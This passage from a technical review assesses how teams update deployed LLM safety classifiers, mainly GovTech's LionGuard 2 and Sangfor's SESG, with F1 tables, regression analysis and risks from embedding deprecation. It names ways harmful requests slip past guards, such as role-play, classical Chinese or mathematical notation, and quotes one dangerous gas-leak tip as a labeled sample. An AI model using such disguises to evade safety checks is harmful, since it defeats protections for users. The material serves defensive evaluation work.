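A poor match between a guard's categories and a benchmark's can make the guard seem to miss content it was never meant to catch. The Singapore comparison maps Llama Guard's defamation category to insults, but most insults aren't defamatory. Llama Guard 4's F1 for insults was 3.0 on RabakBench and 0.6 on BeaverTails. These scores are a valid warning for a team that wants to block insults, but they aren't evidence that the guard has lost an ability.

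Mapping one taxonomy to another can also leave gaps in training data. When Krasnodębska and colleagues converted WildGuard's examples to Llama Guard's taxonomy, four Llama Guard categories had no equivalent: non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. Their own Polish texts covered all four. A team that relied only on the converted examples would have no labels in the new language for some of the most severe harms, and would not notice the gap if it converted its test set the same way.

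A team comparing two versions of the same guard can often avoid mapping categories. Llama Guard 3 and 4 share most of their category codes, so the team can compare them under Meta's own taxonomy, including on privacy and specialized advice. When a mapping is unavoidable, the team can list each unmatched category as untested and write a few test cases for the severe ones.

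## Reports from teams that update deployed guards

Teams that run guards in production can report what most experiments leave out, such as how long an update takes, who approves it and what goes wrong. But such a team usually applies one method to its own product, so its report can't show how another method would have performed. The team also has an interest in a good result and chooses which tests to publish.

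Two detailed reports come from Singapore's GovTech and from Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen. For each update, both teams train a general model on the old and new data together, rather than starting from the deployed guard's weights. This avoids catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense, but the new version can still miss harms that the old one caught if its training data lack them or the general model handles them badly.

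### LionGuard

GovTech's LionGuard 2 replaced the original LionGuard on the government's AI Guardian platform. Its classifier head has 850,000 weights and uses frozen embeddings of 3,072 numbers from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The head returns a safe/unsafe score and a score for each harm category. Tan and colleagues report that training the head takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

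In a pilot test on 31,000 Singlish sentences, Tan and colleagues compared this design, which trains only a small head, with Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned with LoRA. The tuned Llama Guard had an F1 of 89.8 on the Singlish part of RabakBench and 82.1 on GovTech's own test, compared with 85.8 and 82.9 for the small head. Training took 16 hours on a data-center GPU for Llama Guard and 60 seconds on a CPU for the head. They published no English scores for the tuned Llama Guard, so the pilot does not show whether fine-tuning made it worse in English.

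#### Which training data helped

The first LionGuard's training data had very few examples of some harms. Foo and Khoo labeled 138,000 forum posts, and only 82 counted as encouraging self-harm. For version 2, the team cut the training set to 26,207 texts, about 78% of them from local forums. It also added 3,776 English texts from public sources, including 924 from a Reddit data set on suicide.

The classifier had an average F1 of 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 when trained only on public English data, and 81.5 when trained on both. Tan and colleagues conclude that the local data contributed most. Adding the English data raised the average only slightly, but it had a large effect on the F1 scores on three Tamil tests.

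| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish and English (final version) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish with machine-translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Machine-translated Tamil only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

The English data raised the Tamil scores by 16 to 42 points, although the final training set contains no Tamil beyond what Singlish speakers mix into their sentences. This is probably because the embedding model shares features across languages. Training on machine-translated Tamil made the classifier much worse at Tamil. After reading some of the translations, the team suspected that the language model had removed the toxicity or misunderstood the context.

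The team also found that some of its public English data lowered F1 by as much as 30%, and then dropped three data sets, Aegis 2.0, Aya Red-teaming and HateXplain. A language model had already relabeled the English data sets, so conflicting labels may not fully explain the drop. A team that plans to replay public data would do well to test each data set separately, which is easy when retraining takes a minute.

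#### Version 1 and version 2

Version 2 scored higher than version 1 on 16 of the 17 tests in the paper. The table gives F1 for 11 of them.

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GovTech's own test | 53.7 | 77.0 |
| RabakBench, Singlish | 58.4 | 88.1 |
| RabakBench, Chinese | 57.1 | 87.8 |
| RabakBench, Malay | 70.7 | 78.4 |
| RabakBench, Tamil | 69.1 | 66.6 |
| SGHateCheck, Tamil | 17.4 | 64.5 |
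| SGToxicGuard, Tamil | 7.4 | 71.5 |
| BeaverTails, English | 35.0 | 73.7 |
| SORRY-Bench, English | 31.6 | 73.7 |
| OpenAI moderation, English | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, English | 34.7 | 100.0 |

The paper's tables are inconsistent about which RabakBench column is Chinese and which is Malay. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RabakBench, gives Llama Guard 4 a score of 54.2 in Chinese and 65.9 in Malay. This shows that version 2's 87.8 is the Chinese score.

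The English gains are large, but SORRY-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only unsafe prompts, so they can't show whether false alarms increased. BeaverTails and OpenAI's test include harmless texts, and version 2 improved on both.

The RabakBench scores are harder to interpret because about 77% of the benchmark's texts are unsafe. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, nearly as high as version 2's best scores. When the team added random typos to the Singlish texts, version 1's F1 rose from 58.4 to 64.2, perhaps because the typos made it flag more texts.

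The comparison on RabakBench also gives version 2 an advantage. The benchmark's developers, who include the developers of LionGuard 2, generated about a fifth of the original Singlish texts by searching for mistakes in five existing guards, one of them the first LionGuard. The same three language models labeled both the benchmark and version 2's training data, so version 2 may have learned their particular judgments.

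The 2.5-point drop in the Tamil score on RabakBench is weak evidence of a regression. With 1,341 texts, a difference of this size could be chance. A guard that flagged 60% of the texts at random would score about 67, which is between the two versions' scores. Version 2 also did far better than version 1 on the other two Tamil tests.

Still, version 2 is not reliable in Tamil. It correctly classified only 40.7% of 108 Tamil test cases written by native speakers. Because 72 of the cases were unsafe, flagging every case would have been right 66.7% of the time, and flagging none would have been right 33.3% of the time. GovTech describes the system's Tamil support as partial.

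The paper doesn't give category scores for version 1, so readers can't tell whether the update made any category worse. A comparison would also have to account for changes in policy. Version 1 counted hate based on sexual orientation as "hateful", while version 2's labeling instructions put derogatory language about sexuality under "insults". Fewer "hateful" flags on such messages would be intended, as long as the guard still flagged them as insults.

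#### Dependence on a supplier's embeddings

The classifier head works with only one embedding model, because it was trained on that model's 3,072-number embeddings. If the supplier changes the model, GovTech has to retrain and retest the head, even if its policy and training data stay the same.

Retraining a classifier head on new embeddings may not restore the old performance. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of head on two generations of Cohere embeddings. On RabakBench, F1 with the newer generation fell only from 67.9 to 66.2 in Chinese, but from 56.4 to 3.8 in Tamil. A team that accepted this upgrade after testing it only in Chinese would have lost almost all protection in Tamil.

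The paper prints the same Chinese, Malay and Tamil scores for the older model and a Qwen model, so the older model's scores may contain an error. But a separate measurement supports the result. The average similarity between the embeddings of English sentences and their Tamil translations was 0.696 with the older Cohere model and 0.351 with the newer one.

Suppliers also withdraw models. Microsoft lists April 15, 2027 as the retirement date for text-embedding-3-large on its Azure cloud service. In a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*, users reported errors from two older embedding models, and a reply confirmed that Google had deprecated both. In *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers worried about products that relied on a smaller embedding model until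 OpenAI corrected an email that had mistakenly announced the model's withdrawal.

GovTech's LionGuard page now lists two alternatives: version 2.1, which uses Google's hosted embeddings, and a "lite" version, whose embedding model runs on the operator's own computers. Operators who use the lite version can keep the same embedding model for as long as they like.

This also matters for undoing updates. According to the change log of GovTech's *lionguard-v1* (2024), the team uploaded new model files on September 1, 2024, changed the thresholds the next day, and reverted the safe/unsafe classifier on September 18. The team gave no reason in the log. A team that uses hosted embeddings can go back to an old head only while the supplier still offers the embedding model that the head was trained on.

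### Sangfor's self-updating guard

Sangfor's guard is a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for Chinese and English. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, the system that has produced most of the guard's updates since April 2026. The paper covers six rounds of updates. Three taught the guard to recognize harmful requests disguised as role-play or written in classical Chinese or mathematical notation. The other three taught it to catch harms it had not covered: false claims about which country owns a territory, dangerous safety advice and help with gambling.

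A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 if it needs an extra correction stage. Staff spend about two of those hours confirming the problem and preparing examples. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat.

#### From a missed threat to training data

Each round starts when Sangfor's security testers confirm that the guard has a gap. They collect new ways of disguising harmful messages from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. New kinds of harm are harder to notice because the messages look ordinary. Most are found by customers, such as a bank that notices the guard letting through requests for help with gambling.

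SESG also searches live traffic for unfamiliar topics. It computes an embedding of each conversation and averages its distance from the ten most similar training examples. If this average is higher than for 99% of the training examples, SESG sets the conversation aside. Once it has set aside at least 30 similar conversations, the testers decide whether the group represents a new harm, a harmless change in what users discuss, or noise.

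AdaptiveGuard has no such human check and relies entirely on whether an input is unfamiliar. In Sangfor's tests, its detector did not flag the false territorial claims or the dangerous advice.

The testers then describe the boundary between harmful and harmless cases and supply at least 30 examples. Several language models use these to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. In most rounds, half the examples are in Chinese and half are in English.

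For a new kind of harm, every harmless example is close to the boundary. One harmful text about a gas leak advises switching on an exhaust fan, which could ignite the gas, while its harmless counterpart advises opening the windows and leaving. Both have the same topic and tone, so the guard can't separate them by flagging every mention of gas. For a new disguise, most harmless examples are ordinary requests written in the same style, and 20% to 30% are harder cases. These examples teach the guard that classical Chinese, for example, is not harmful in itself.

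#### Rebalancing toward the guard's own errors

Before training, SESG runs the deployed guard eight times on each new example. An example counts as hard if the guard makes at least one mistake or has an average confidence of 0.8 or lower. SESG adds all hard examples to the training set. It also adds easy examples, equal in number to 50% of the hard examples for the label the guard already handles better and 25% for the other label.

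In the role-play round, for example, the original guard's main problem was false alarms. It caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones. The new training set had 2,235 examples, including about 280 easy harmless ones and 280 easy harmful ones. The published totals imply that the rest were about 1,100 hard harmless examples and 570 hard harmful ones. After the round, the guard caught 98% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones.

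Ming and colleagues compared this selection with three alternatives. The table gives F1 for two rounds.

| New examples used in training | Gambling | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Hard examples only | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| Hard examples, with more easy ones for the label handled worse | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Hard examples, with more easy ones for the label handled better (SESG) | 98.6 | 98.4 |

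Leaving out the easy examples lowered scores by eight or nine points, so a team that trains only on its guard's mistakes risks making the guard worse. Training on SESG's selection worked about as well as training on the full set. SESG's advantage on gambling amounts to nine test items, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The main benefit is a smaller training set, which matters because Sangfor reuses the selected examples in every later round.

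As with DuoGuard, this kind of selection can raise the share of wrong labels. Before SESG measures difficulty, a language model checks the labels using instructions specific to each threat.

#### The routing step

Sangfor then trains a new guard from the general Qwen model on all the data it has kept so far. An equation in the paper's overview shows training starting from the deployed guard instead, but the detailed description and the discussion of the results both say that each round starts afresh. Next, SESG chooses one of three actions based on F1:

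- If the score on the new threat is below 90, it generates new training data.
- If the score is at least 95 and no earlier threat has dropped by more than five points, the new version can be released.
- In all other cases, it trains the guard further with reinforcement learning on all the accumulated data, then tests it again.

If a second attempt with new data fails, the staff take over.

The five-point limit is loose for a severe harm. The test for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful texts, and the guard's F1 on it was about 99. The guard could miss 12 more of these texts, lowering recall from about 98% to 89%, and still pass. The limit also applies to each round separately, so small losses could add up across rounds. The published rule checks only the threats from earlier rounds and sets no minimum for the harm categories the original guard already covered.

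#### Scores on earlier threats

Sangfor's paper retests each threat after every later round, which the sequential AdaptiveGuard experiment did not do. The table gives F1.

| Threat, in order of training | Original guard | Right after its round | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
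| Gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Backward transfer over the first five threats is −0.25 points, so the guard forgot almost nothing it had learned since the first round. Replaying all the earlier examples probably explains most of this, but the paper includes no version trained without replay.

Small losses occurred even with full replay. After the first stage of training in round five, F1 on all four earlier threats was 1.5 to 2.0 points below the previous version's. Reinforcement learning then brought all four to within 0.4 points of their old scores or above. It also lowered the score on mathematical notation, which the guard had not yet trained on, from 73.2 to 68.7. SESG's routing rule would not detect this loss because it checks only the new threat and earlier ones.

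#### General screening ability

Ming and colleagues also claim, based on six public tests, that the guard kept its general screening ability. The table gives the guard's original F1 score, its lowest score in rounds one to five, and its final score.

| Test | Original guard | Lowest, rounds 1–5 | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 86.6 |
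| XSTest | 79.7 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77.0 | 73.8 | 76.8 |
| CHiSafetyBench | 88.5 | 88.5 | 91.6 |
| S-Eval | 93.7 | 91.1 | 94.7 |

The final guard scored higher than the original on five tests and 0.2 points lower on the sixth. The researchers repeated all six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and no general score fell by more than 1.7 points between the original and final versions. These results are good evidence that average performance held up.

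The averages may still hide losses in some categories. Sangfor sorts its harmful seed examples into ten categories, but the paper doesn't give test scores for each one. It also doesn't report recall and false-positive rates separately for the general tests, so it is unclear whether the four-point drop on OpenAI's test in round four came from missed harmful content, false positives, or both.

The tests for the six new threats don't show whether the guard still catches everything the original version caught, because they cover what it learned during the updates. To check for losses, Sangfor would need a retention set for each of the ten categories in both languages.

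#### Threats without published scores

Sangfor reports 15 new threats between April and June 2026, and SESG handled 14 of them without staff having to take over. The researchers chose the six rounds from these 14 as representative and give no scores for the other eight.

The one failure was an attack in a low-resource language that the paper does not name. SESG failed twice, and the security testers took over. Ming and colleagues explain that the language models that write the training data are weak in such languages, so the examples are poor. GovTech had a similar problem with machine-translated Tamil, and its developers plan to look for better translations.
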